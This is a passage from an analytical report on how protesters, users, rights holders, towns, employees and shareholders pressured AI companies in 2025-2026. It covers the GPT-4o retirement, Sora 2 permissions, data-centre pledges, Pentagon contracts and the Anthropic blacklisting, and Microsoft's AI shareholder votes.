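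PauseAI had widened its coalition for the march. One partner, Pull the Plug, campaigns against harm from existing AI products, and another, Assemble, promotes citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public deliberate on policy. The day ended with a discussion in the style of these assemblies. The partnerships brought in people who cared more about present harms than about extinction, and spread the message across more demands, including a call for the British government to legislate.

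Four days before the London march, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. On 21 March, Stop The AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and then xAI, asking Amodei, Altman and Musk to commit to a conditional pause. Campbell described "dozens" of protesters outside Anthropic. Futurism reported that Trazzi called the march the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both may be right, since earlier American AI safety protests had been small. Reichstadter, who had held a hunger strike outside Anthropic six months earlier, took part.

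The crowds were too small to disrupt the companies' work, and there is no sign that the marches changed any company's plans. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still urged Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments".

That month, Hassabis called for an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before their launch, Semafor reported. If it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. This was more concrete than his answer at Davos because it included an institution, a deadline and an event that might trigger a slowdown. The marchers wanted a pause to begin when every company agreed to one, whereas Hassabis wanted testers to find a serious danger first.

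His proposal left the decision to act with Washington, and the protesters also began to appeal to government. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, Trazzi announced that a later march would go from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to San Francisco's City Hall, where marchers would ask the mayor and the city's supervisors to impose a pause.

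## Campaigns by users, rights holders and towns near data centres, 2025 to 2026

The marchers of early 2026 could not withhold anything AI companies needed, but ChatGPT subscribers could cancel, film studios could sue or refuse to license their characters, and local councils could refuse permits for data centres. These groups mostly objected to a particular product or building, and AI companies responded to them more quickly than to the marchers.

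### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of users posted petitions and complaints within hours. One student told Sam Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Other users had built their work around GPT-4o's behaviour. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5 also had technical faults, including a broken switch that sent requests to the wrong version of the model.

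Altman took questions on Reddit, and complaints soon filled the thread. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reported that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. On 12 August it returned the model to the main menu for every paying tier, but not for free users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever removed it again.

There is strong evidence that the protest led OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. The change met the protesters' demand, came within five days, and was not prompted by any new law. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that it acted after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay $20 and $200 a month respectively. Companies rarely admit this so plainly. The concession also required little of OpenAI, because GPT-4o already existed and GPT-5 stayed the default. Facebook made a similar concession in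 2006, when it added privacy settings but kept News Feed.

Lai's study suggests why the anger spread. Two researchers coded 1,482 English posts that carried the hashtag #keep4o in the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. Users who complained of losing their choice of model were more likely to write about rights and consent. Lai treats this as an association and warns that the posts came from only 381 accounts, so the study is weak evidence of how many subscribers were ready to leave.

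### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI began to scale back the concession in September 2025. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the company started moving some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user had selected. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

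Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that this meant about 100,000 people. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) objected that most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not select the model. The percentage did understate GPT-4o's popularity among subscribers, but OpenAI had to decide whether to keep running the model for the people who used it, and there were few of them by the company's standards.

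The campaigners asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o, publish its weights so that others could run it, and apologise. They threatened a mass cancellation on 13 February if OpenAI refused. Small (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* that more than 21,000 people signed a petition. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

The same threat had worked in August, but most users had since moved to newer models, so OpenAI had less to lose from cancellations. Keeping GPT-4o had also become riskier because several wrongful-death lawsuits named it. OpenAI's announcement does not mention those lawsuits, so how much they influenced the decision is a matter of inference. The QuitGPT boycott over OpenAI's work for the Pentagon soon gave subscribers another reason to cancel.

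Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and OpenAI gave 15 days. The campaigners called that a breach, but OpenAI could reply that it had never specified a number of days. A promise of 90 days would have settled the argument. Wang and colleagues drew the same lesson from the White House promises, recommending that companies state what will count as keeping a promise.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API, which developers use to build on its models, and some users tried to rebuild their old companions there. But Wu notes that on 17 February OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the model in ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version it still offered dated from November 2024.

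### Sora 2 and the move towards permission

OpenAI launched Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an app that turned written prompts into short videos with sound. A living person's likeness was supposed to appear only with that person's consent, but characters could be used by default. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was telling studios and talent agencies to opt out if they wanted their property excluded, according to *Sam Altman says Sora will add ‘granular,’ opt-in copyright controls* (Ha, 2025).

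An opt-out rule leaves owners to object to uses of their work. Users could make hundreds of videos of a character before its owner noticed one, and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA said that rights holders could not feasibly find every use. MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025) describes a video of SpongeBob SquarePants cooking illegal drugs and others of Martin Luther King delivering an altered version of his "I Have a Dream" speech.

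In *Sora update #1*, published three days after the launch, Altman promised rights holders more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid their use. He also planned to share some revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to be used. He presented the changes as learning from feedback, and wrote that many rights holders were excited by "interactive fan fiction".

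The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) came out on 6 October, after Altman's post, and the large talent agencies published their objections later. These public statements therefore cannot have caused Altman's first concession, although private complaints may have. The association, whose members include Amazon's film studio, was not satisfied and insisted that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job and that copyright law already applied.

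Performers, by contrast, complained that an existing rule requiring their consent did not work. The actor Bryan Cranston told SAG-AFTRA that users had generated his likeness without his consent. On 20 October he, the union, talent agencies and OpenAI issued a joint statement. OpenAI apologised and promised to strengthen its safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. It also backed the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill on digital replicas. California already required performers' consent for such replicas.

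OpenAI gave dead people the weakest protection against being depicted in Sora. On 17 October 2025 it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained. Other estates could ask for the same treatment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025), but they had to opt out.

| Who or what appears | Rule at launch | Rule after October 2025 |
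|---|---|---|
| Studios' characters | Allowed unless the owner objects | The owner decides; OpenAI blocks well-known characters from the public feed |
| Living performers | Allowed only with consent, but the filters fail | The same rule, with a promise of better filters |
| Historical figures | Allowed | Allowed unless the estate objects |

OpenAI's responses varied with each group's leverage. Studios could bring copyright claims, and they owned characters that OpenAI wanted to use. In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora for three years and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Disney's right to refuse gave that licence much of its value. Estates could embarrass OpenAI, as Martin Luther King Jr.'s did, but most had fewer lawyers and no film catalogue to license.

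There was little time to test these rules before OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora and wind down the Disney partnership (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal*, 2026). The app went offline on 26 April. OpenAI cited growing demand for computing power and a shift towards research for robotics. The permission rules may have made the app less fun to use, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that they led to the closure.

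### Towns against data centres

Companies train and run AI models in data centres, which are warehouses full of computers. Data centres use a lot of electricity, many use water for cooling, and neighbours complain about noise from fans and generators. A data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, so residents can stop one by persuading a council or state regulator to reject it.

Data Center Watch, a research project of the firm 10a Labs, tracks this opposition in the United States. It valued the projects blocked or delayed in 2025 at $156 billion, according to The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts at least 75 such projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 over the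 same quarter. In the second quarter, opponents blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

These totals overstate what campaigners have won, because they combine cancelled projects with delayed ones, which developers can still build later. They also cover the whole industry, so only some of the money belongs to frontier AI companies. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives an estimate of $64 billion in halted investment for the third quarter. That estimate may count a narrower set of projects, since it is slightly lower than the second quarter's total even though the headline reports that cancellations doubled.

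Residents are right that data centres can raise their electricity bills. A utility usually recovers the cost of new power lines from all its customers, at rates that a state commission approves. If a utility spends $600 million on lines for a data centre and spreads the cost over a million households for 20 years, each household pays $30 a year, before interest. The data centre's demand can also push up the market price of power. If that price rises by half a cent per kilowatt-hour, a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays another $50. In this example, a company that pays only for the lines removes the $30 charge but not the $50 one.

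### Promises to pay for power

Between January and March 2026 the companies made a series of promises about these costs.

| Promise | What the company undertakes | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January | To ask for electricity rates high enough to cover the full cost of serving its data centres; to replenish more water than it uses; to seek no local property-tax cuts | State commissions for the rates, councils for the tax, mainly Microsoft itself for the water |
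| OpenAI, January | To pay its own way on energy, so that its Stargate data centres do not raise local bills, with a separate plan for each site | Depends on what each local plan discloses |
| Anthropic, February | To pay for all the grid upgrades that connect its data centres, add new generation to match its demand, and cover the price rises it causes in the meantime | Utilities for the upgrades; the price effect depends on an estimate |
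| Ratepayer Protection Pledge, March | To supply or buy new power for data centres and pay for the lines that deliver it | State commissions for the rates; the pledge has no penalty |

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the software company Oracle signed the pledge at the White House. Anthropic did not, but its promise is the most specific of the four because it covers both ways a data centre can raise bills. The second is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the price of power would have been without the data centre, so whoever builds the estimate largely decides what the company owes. Anthropic's promise also applies to data centres built for it, but it made no equally firm promise about capacity it rents in other companies' buildings.

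The other payments are easier to check in principle, because commissions examine utilities' costs in public proceedings. But some utilities keep their contracts with large customers confidential, so a resident may be unable to confirm that a company has paid its share.

The promises match the complaint about bills and came after a year of growing local resistance, but pressure from the White House could also explain them. The day before Microsoft made its promise, President Trump announced that his administration had been working with the company to keep data centres from raising household bills, and the March pledge was a White House initiative. Politicians were responding to the same anger over electricity prices, so towns probably influenced the companies partly through politicians. The industry also had a direct reason to act, because $156 billion of projects were blocked or delayed in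 2025.

Opposition did not subside after the four promises. They all date from the opponents' record quarter, although many of those disputes must have begun earlier. The second-quarter figure was lower, perhaps because the promises helped or only because fewer legislatures and councils were making decisions. According to Data Center Watch, South Dakota's governor signed two laws in March that impose new requirements on large data centres to cover infrastructure costs, so companies there can no longer treat the matter as voluntary.

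### Leverage or low cost

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days and promised studios more control three days after Sora's launch, while towns waited months for promises about electricity. GPT-4o's return was also easier for outsiders to check, because any subscriber could see the model in ChatGPT's menu, whereas a household cannot tell from its electricity bill whether Microsoft has covered its data centres' power costs.

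All these concessions were fairly cheap, including the promises about power. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $525 million at an assumed $60 each. Building and equipping the site costs tens of billions, so a company in a hurry would rather pay extra for electricity than leave it idle.

But a demand that is easy to meet does not always get a response. Michaël Trazzi, on hunger strike, asked DeepMind to promise to stop if every rival did. Agreeing would have required almost nothing of the company, but he got no reply. With Sora, OpenAI gave studios control over popular characters but gave the estates of dead celebrities only the right to object, even though the characters probably mattered more to the app. The company responded because of the leverage these groups had, and which part of a demand it met depended on how burdensome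 that part was.

Some 59 per cent of Americans oppose an AI data centre in their own community, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community*, and many of them want it not to be built at all. The companies offered to pay for the power and kept building, which does not meet that demand. Local activists have stopped projects in Indiana and Missouri, as Pi and colleagues note, but a developer refused in one county can apply in the next. The German drug company Hoechst similarly moved its biotechnology investment abroad. Moving to another site is becoming harder in the United States, where opponents are now organised in 49 states.

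## Pentagon contracts: employee letters and the ChatGPT boycott, 2026

In early 2026, the US military pressed AI companies to lift their limits on how it could use their models. Employees of Google and OpenAI, along with some ChatGPT users, opposed the demand and won changes at OpenAI but none at Google.

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put the words "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. His memo set out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that the military must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

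Claude was the first frontier model on the government's classified networks, but Anthropic's contracts had always excluded two uses. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, named them as mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought current models were too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

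Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. By his account, Anthropic's exceptions would not have prevented anything the military wanted to do. But Amodei was worried about legal surveillance, and officials objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

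Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept the new term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Officials threatened to stop using Claude, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to force it to remove the safeguards. Amodei refused on the 26th. He said the Pentagon's latest wording had "made virtually no progress" on either limit, Fortune (2026) reported.

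The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which the government had previously applied only to foreign companies. In March the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude. Hegseth had also said that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, but Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter was much narrower, covering only their use of Claude in work for the department.

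Anthropic set its limits before any petition about them, so campaigners cannot take credit for its refusal. But the refusal gave employees at other companies a standard to hold their own employers to.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

Before Hegseth's deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. They believed officials were trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while staff at each company didn't know the other's position.

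The signatories had identified the same problem that kept store managers in Austin from desegregating alone. If one company refuses a contract, it loses the contract to a rival, so managers may all accept even if they would all prefer to refuse. A letter signed by employees of both companies could at least show managers at each one that the other's staff would object too.

By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed the open letter (Axios, *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026). By 28 February, 573 had signed at Google and 93 at OpenAI (*Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns*, 2026). The total was nearly 900 by 10 March (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). The organisers, who said they belonged to no AI company or political group, checked that every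 signatory worked where they claimed to. About half of the first 450 signatories kept their names private.

The signatories on 28 February made up about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people employed by Google's parent and roughly 1 per cent of OpenAI's workforce of fewer than 10,000. In 2023, 97 per cent of OpenAI's staff had told the board they might leave, whereas the 2026 signatories wrote only that they hoped their leaders would agree.

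On 27 February, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI would draw the same red lines as Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. Later that day, hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

### OpenAI's contract and the backlash

The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes", close to the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) defends the agreement as safer than any earlier deal of its kind, including Anthropic's. The models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters OpenAI controlled, and OpenAI engineers with security clearances would work alongside the military. OpenAI also said it had asked the government to offer every AI company the same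 terms and that it opposed the label on Anthropic.

Many users saw OpenAI as profiting from a rival's punishment. Campaigners using the name QuitGPT urged people to drop ChatGPT, and posts about leaving it received tens of thousands of votes on Reddit. On 3 March about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. Most of the protesters interviewed used AI regularly, and many had recently switched to another chatbot. Their complaints included surveillance, billionaires, data centres and human extinction. Some could cite details of the contract, while others had seen only a headline or two.

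QuitGPT's organisers said that 1.5 million people had taken action, according to WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, but taking action need not mean cancelling a paid subscription. In June 2025 OpenAI had won a one-year Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, which, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), was the deal it was now revising. A subscriber on the $20 plan pays $240 a year, so about 830,000 cancellations would have cost OpenAI as much over a year as the contract's maximum value. OpenAI could have survived losing the contract or those subscribers, since $200 million was less than 1 per cent of its revenue, which was running at $25 billion a year by the end of February. But if all 1.5 million people had cancelled $20 plans, OpenAI would have lost more over a year than the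 contract was worth.

On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI published additional terms. Altman admitted that the original announcement "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to City AM's *OpenAI rewrites Pentagon AI deal following backlash*. The table paraphrases the parts of the contract OpenAI has made public.

| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | Wording added on 2 March |
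|---|---|---|
| General permission | The Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes | No change |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, as existing law provides | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The Pentagon understands the ban to cover deliberate tracking or monitoring with bought data |
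| Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not excluded, but they must follow surveillance law and have a foreign intelligence purpose | OpenAI says the Pentagon has agreed that they will not use the models without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The models may not direct weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The models may not take decisions that law or Pentagon policy reserves for a person | No change |

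### What the amended terms guarantee

The clause on bought data was the most valuable gain, because it covers the legal form of surveillance that Amodei had warned about. On 28 February, OpenAI had said it was confident that the first version ruled out mass surveillance. According to TechRadar, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown later conceded that the original wording had "left legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could make legal surveillance possible.

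Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use the models for certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of the contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The published wording also leaves gaps. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" may not cover information about Americans that the military collects while watching someone else. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban goes no further than the laws it lists. The promise about the NSA appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the contract language the company quotes.

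The limit on weapons is weaker because it applies only where law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published text, only the sentence on testing weapons cites a dated directive, while the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. This could matter because a presidential memorandum known as NSPM-11 orders Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

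OpenAI relies more on its technical controls. It argues that a model running in the cloud cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, which would need the model on the device. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed his company's deal agreed that today's models are too large and slow to run inside a drone. But outsiders cannot inspect a classified network to see whether the controls work. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that such secrecy would make it much harder to understand what military AI does in war.

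### Who moved OpenAI

Public anger almost certainly caused the amendment. The new terms addressed the main complaint within three days, Altman apologised for how the deal had looked, and no court or new law had intervened. It is harder to tell how much each form of pressure contributed. The San Francisco protest was the day after OpenAI published the new terms, so it cannot have prompted them, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking more safeguards later that week. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024, resigned over the deal and said that the limits on surveillance and lethal weapons "deserved more deliberation than they got". Fortune reported her departure on 10 March, eight days after the amendment, and nothing suggests that it influenced the terms.

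Employees probably shaped the content of the change more than customers did. Most people cancelling an app would never notice a loophole for data bought from brokers, but researchers read contracts for such details. Altman sent the new language to his staff in an internal memo before he posted it publicly, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*. In a leaked message about the original deal, Amodei wrote that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because "they cared about placating employees", and he dismissed its safeguards as mostly "safety theater". He was a competitor writing in anger, and he later apologised for the tone.

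The staff letter "We Will Not Be Divided" asked OpenAI to join Anthropic in refusing, but OpenAI kept the contract, which still permitted use for all lawful purposes.

### Google's agreement

In February, more than 100 Google AI researchers had asked for the same limits in a letter to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, who had already voiced support for Anthropic's position. They wanted Google to rule out using its Gemini models for surveillance of American citizens or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, The Decoder reported. In March, Dean joined more than 30 employees of Google and OpenAI in a court brief supporting Anthropic. They signed in a personal capacity, so the brief did not commit either company to anything.

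In late April, news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal, and the total had reached about 1,000 by early May, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. Google went ahead with the deal, and managers told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" worked with the US military and would keep doing so. The researcher complained that Google never clearly told employees it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it.

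Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's. Under them, the models are "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Bullock reads the terms as requiring Google to adjust any safety filter that blocks something lawful the government wants to do, and he found no equivalent of OpenAI's guarantee on surveillance. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, called it "shameful". Google had withdrawn its written ban on weapons work the year before, so the petitioners had no company rule to cite.

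### Why OpenAI gave ground and Google did not

Google probably could have had OpenAI's surveillance clause if it had asked. The Pentagon had already agreed to that wording in March, and OpenAI had asked officials to offer its terms to every company. So the difficulty of conceding does not explain why Google's staff got nothing. Google faced weaker pressure, for several reasons.

OpenAI signed at a very bad time for its reputation, on the day the government punished Anthropic and Altman told his staff that he shared Anthropic's limits. By the time Google signed two months later, OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and by early May Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia had too. Google's managers could argue that the terms were normal in the industry and that refusing them carried serious legal and business risks. The DeepMind researcher thought managers were hoping that people had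 "moved on". The Pentagon also had less reason to accommodate Google than it had to accommodate OpenAI. In early March it had just expelled a supplier whose model it used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but by late April it had several other suppliers.

Customers could also hurt OpenAI more easily than they could hurt Google. ChatGPT is OpenAI's main product, while Google earns most of its money from advertising. Anyone unhappy with OpenAI's deal could move to Claude, made by the company that had refused. No comparable boycott of Gemini formed, and one of the protesters outside OpenAI had switched to it from ChatGPT.

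Conditions inside Google help explain why about 1,000 people signed the 2026 letter, compared with more than 4,000 who signed against Maven. Many internal mailing lists had closed, so some employees did not know about the 2026 letter, and a weaker job market had made resignations less of a threat. But OpenAI's employees faced the same job market, so it cannot explain the difference between the two companies. Timing and customers probably mattered most, although two cases are too few to measure each cause separately.

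### The price of refusing

Managers at both companies could also see what had happened to Anthropic. The company says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Luders's model would have predicted that Anthropic would give way, because the Pentagon could damage it badly and accepting the new term would have cost it little money. It held out, as William Craig did in Northern Ireland. The most likely reason is conviction, though the refusal also won it admirers among ChatGPT's users and rivals' staff. Anthropic kept its two limits on a customer, but on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, it published the new safety framework that dropped its promise to pause, which would have slowed its own research.

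Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March. In August she struck down the designation made under the narrower law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the administration's evidence for those actions "slim".

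In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second label. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Anthropic could still work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported, but it was shut out of defence contracts when Google made its decision later that month.

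On 25 September the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote switch for turning Claude off. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that its good intentions made no difference because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why". The majority also decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

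In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law targets sabotage and deception and does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its own product. She warned that any replacement for Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Google and OpenAI would take that risk if they refused a military use at their employees' request.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree, because the full court has overturned pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The outcome may matter more to future employee petitions than their content. NSPM-11 already tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly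 act against the administration's policies on military AI. If the September ruling stands, the Pentagon can also exclude a company from its supply chain for insisting on its own limits.

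## Shareholder proposals and votes, 2023 to 2026

Google's managers did not have to respond to the employees who opposed its Pentagon agreement. Shareholders of a listed company can object more formally through proposals, on which the board states its position and the company publishes the vote count.

### How a proposal reaches a vote

Few shareholders attend annual meetings. Most vote by proxy, authorising someone, usually a company official, to cast their votes as instructed. The company sends them a voting form and a description of each item, and a proposal missing from those papers has almost no chance of passing. Since 1942 the SEC has therefore required companies to include shareholders' proposals, under what is now Rule 14a-8. The Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) traces the requirement to the SEC's view that leaving out a proposal managers knew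 about would mislead voters.

An investor can file a proposal with as little as $2,000 in shares held for three years, or $25,000 held for one. The company can leave it out if the filer misses a deadline or cannot prove ownership. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform* summarises thirteen other grounds for leaving a proposal out. One covers matters that state law does not let shareholders decide, and another covers "ordinary business operations", which are the managers' job.

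Companies have long used these grounds against requests about their effects on society. Around 1951, a Greyhound shareholder recommended that the bus company consider ending segregated seating in the South, and SEC staff let Greyhound omit the proposal. During the Vietnam War, Dow Chemical cited ordinary business when shareholders asked it to stop making napalm. The SEC sided with Dow without explaining which ground applied. Proposals on social questions nonetheless became more common in the late 1960s and 1970s.

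Votes on shareholder proposals are normally advisory because state law gives the board, not the shareholders, the power to manage the company. The SEC concluded that a proposal ordering a company to act is generally improper, so filers word nearly all proposals as requests. A board can legally ignore a request that wins a majority, although the same shareholders vote on whether to re-elect the directors.

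Many proposals never reach a vote because the filer withdraws them in return for an agreement. A company that agrees to publish part of what the filer wants avoids a public vote, and the filer gets a definite result instead of a probable defeat. Vote tables omit these settlements, so they understate what shareholders have won.

### Microsoft's votes on AI

Microsoft's results are the easiest to interpret because no founder decides the outcome. Each share carries one vote, according to Open MIC, an American non-profit that organises investors around technology issues.

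The first AI proposal came to a vote in December 2023. Arjuna Capital, a Boston investment adviser, led a request for an annual report on the risks of Microsoft's role in spreading misinformation through generative AI. The proposal won 21.2 per cent of the votes, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, an entry in an international investor network's database. The table shows the results of this and later proposals. The 2024 figures also come from PRI, and the 2025 figures are Microsoft's own count (Microsoft 2025).

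| Meeting | What the proposal asked Microsoft to report on | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Risks from AI misinformation | 21.2% |
| December 2024 | Risks from AI misinformation, again | 18.7% |
| December 2024 | Risks from improper use of outside data to train AI | 36.2% |
| December 2025 | Risks from improper use of outside data to train AI, again | 13.4% |
| December 2025 | Data centres in countries with poor human rights records, such as Saudi Arabia | 27.5% |
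| December 2025 | Whether its human rights checks stop customers misusing its AI and cloud services | 26.3% |
| December 2025 | AI tools for finding and producing oil and gas | 8.8% |
| December 2025 | Risks of censorship by generative AI | 0.7% |
| December 2026 | Human rights checks on customers, again | Vote due on 8 December |

Microsoft's board recommended voting against all the 2024 and 2025 proposals, and none passed. In 2024 shareholders also rejected a request for a report on the risks of weapons development (Microsoft's *Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders* (2024)).

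Support for the request about training data fell by almost two-thirds in a year, although the wording barely changed between PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability* and its *Report on AI Data Usage Oversight at Microsoft Corporation*. Large fund managers may have become warier of such proposals, which attracted three congressional hearings and an executive order in 2025. But the two human rights proposals at the same meeting won about twice as much support. Four months earlier, the Guardian had reported that the Israeli military kept phone recordings on Microsoft's cloud, which gave those proposals a recent and specific case to cite.

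A proposal filed by a small group of investors can also win votes from holders of far more stock. The 60 investors who filed the 2025 proposal on human rights checks held about $80 million in Microsoft shares. Holders of 1.34 billion shares, worth hundreds of billions of dollars, voted for it.

### How a founder's votes turn a majority into a defeat

At Meta and Alphabet, the published percentage is a much weaker guide to what investors want, because the founders' shares carry extra votes. Suppose a company has 1,000 votes, of which its founder holds 600 and outside investors hold 400. If the outside investors back a proposal for a report on AI risks by 220 votes to 180 and the founder opposes it, the company reports 22 per cent support, although 55 per cent of the outside votes were in favour. Even if every outside investor had voted for the proposal, it would have failed with 40 per cent.

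Low turnout can lower the figure further, because the founder always votes but some small investors don't. If outside investors holding 100 votes stay away and the rest split as before, the proposal gets 165 votes out of 900, or about 18 per cent.

Campaigners therefore exclude insiders' votes. By Open MIC's count, AI misinformation proposals in 2024 won 45.7 per cent of independent shareholders' votes at Alphabet and 53.6 per cent at Meta. At the invented company, 53.6 per cent of the outside votes would appear as 21 per cent of all votes. The filers of a proposal at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police, say that 56 per cent of investors other than insiders voted for an assessment of the company's effects on human rights.

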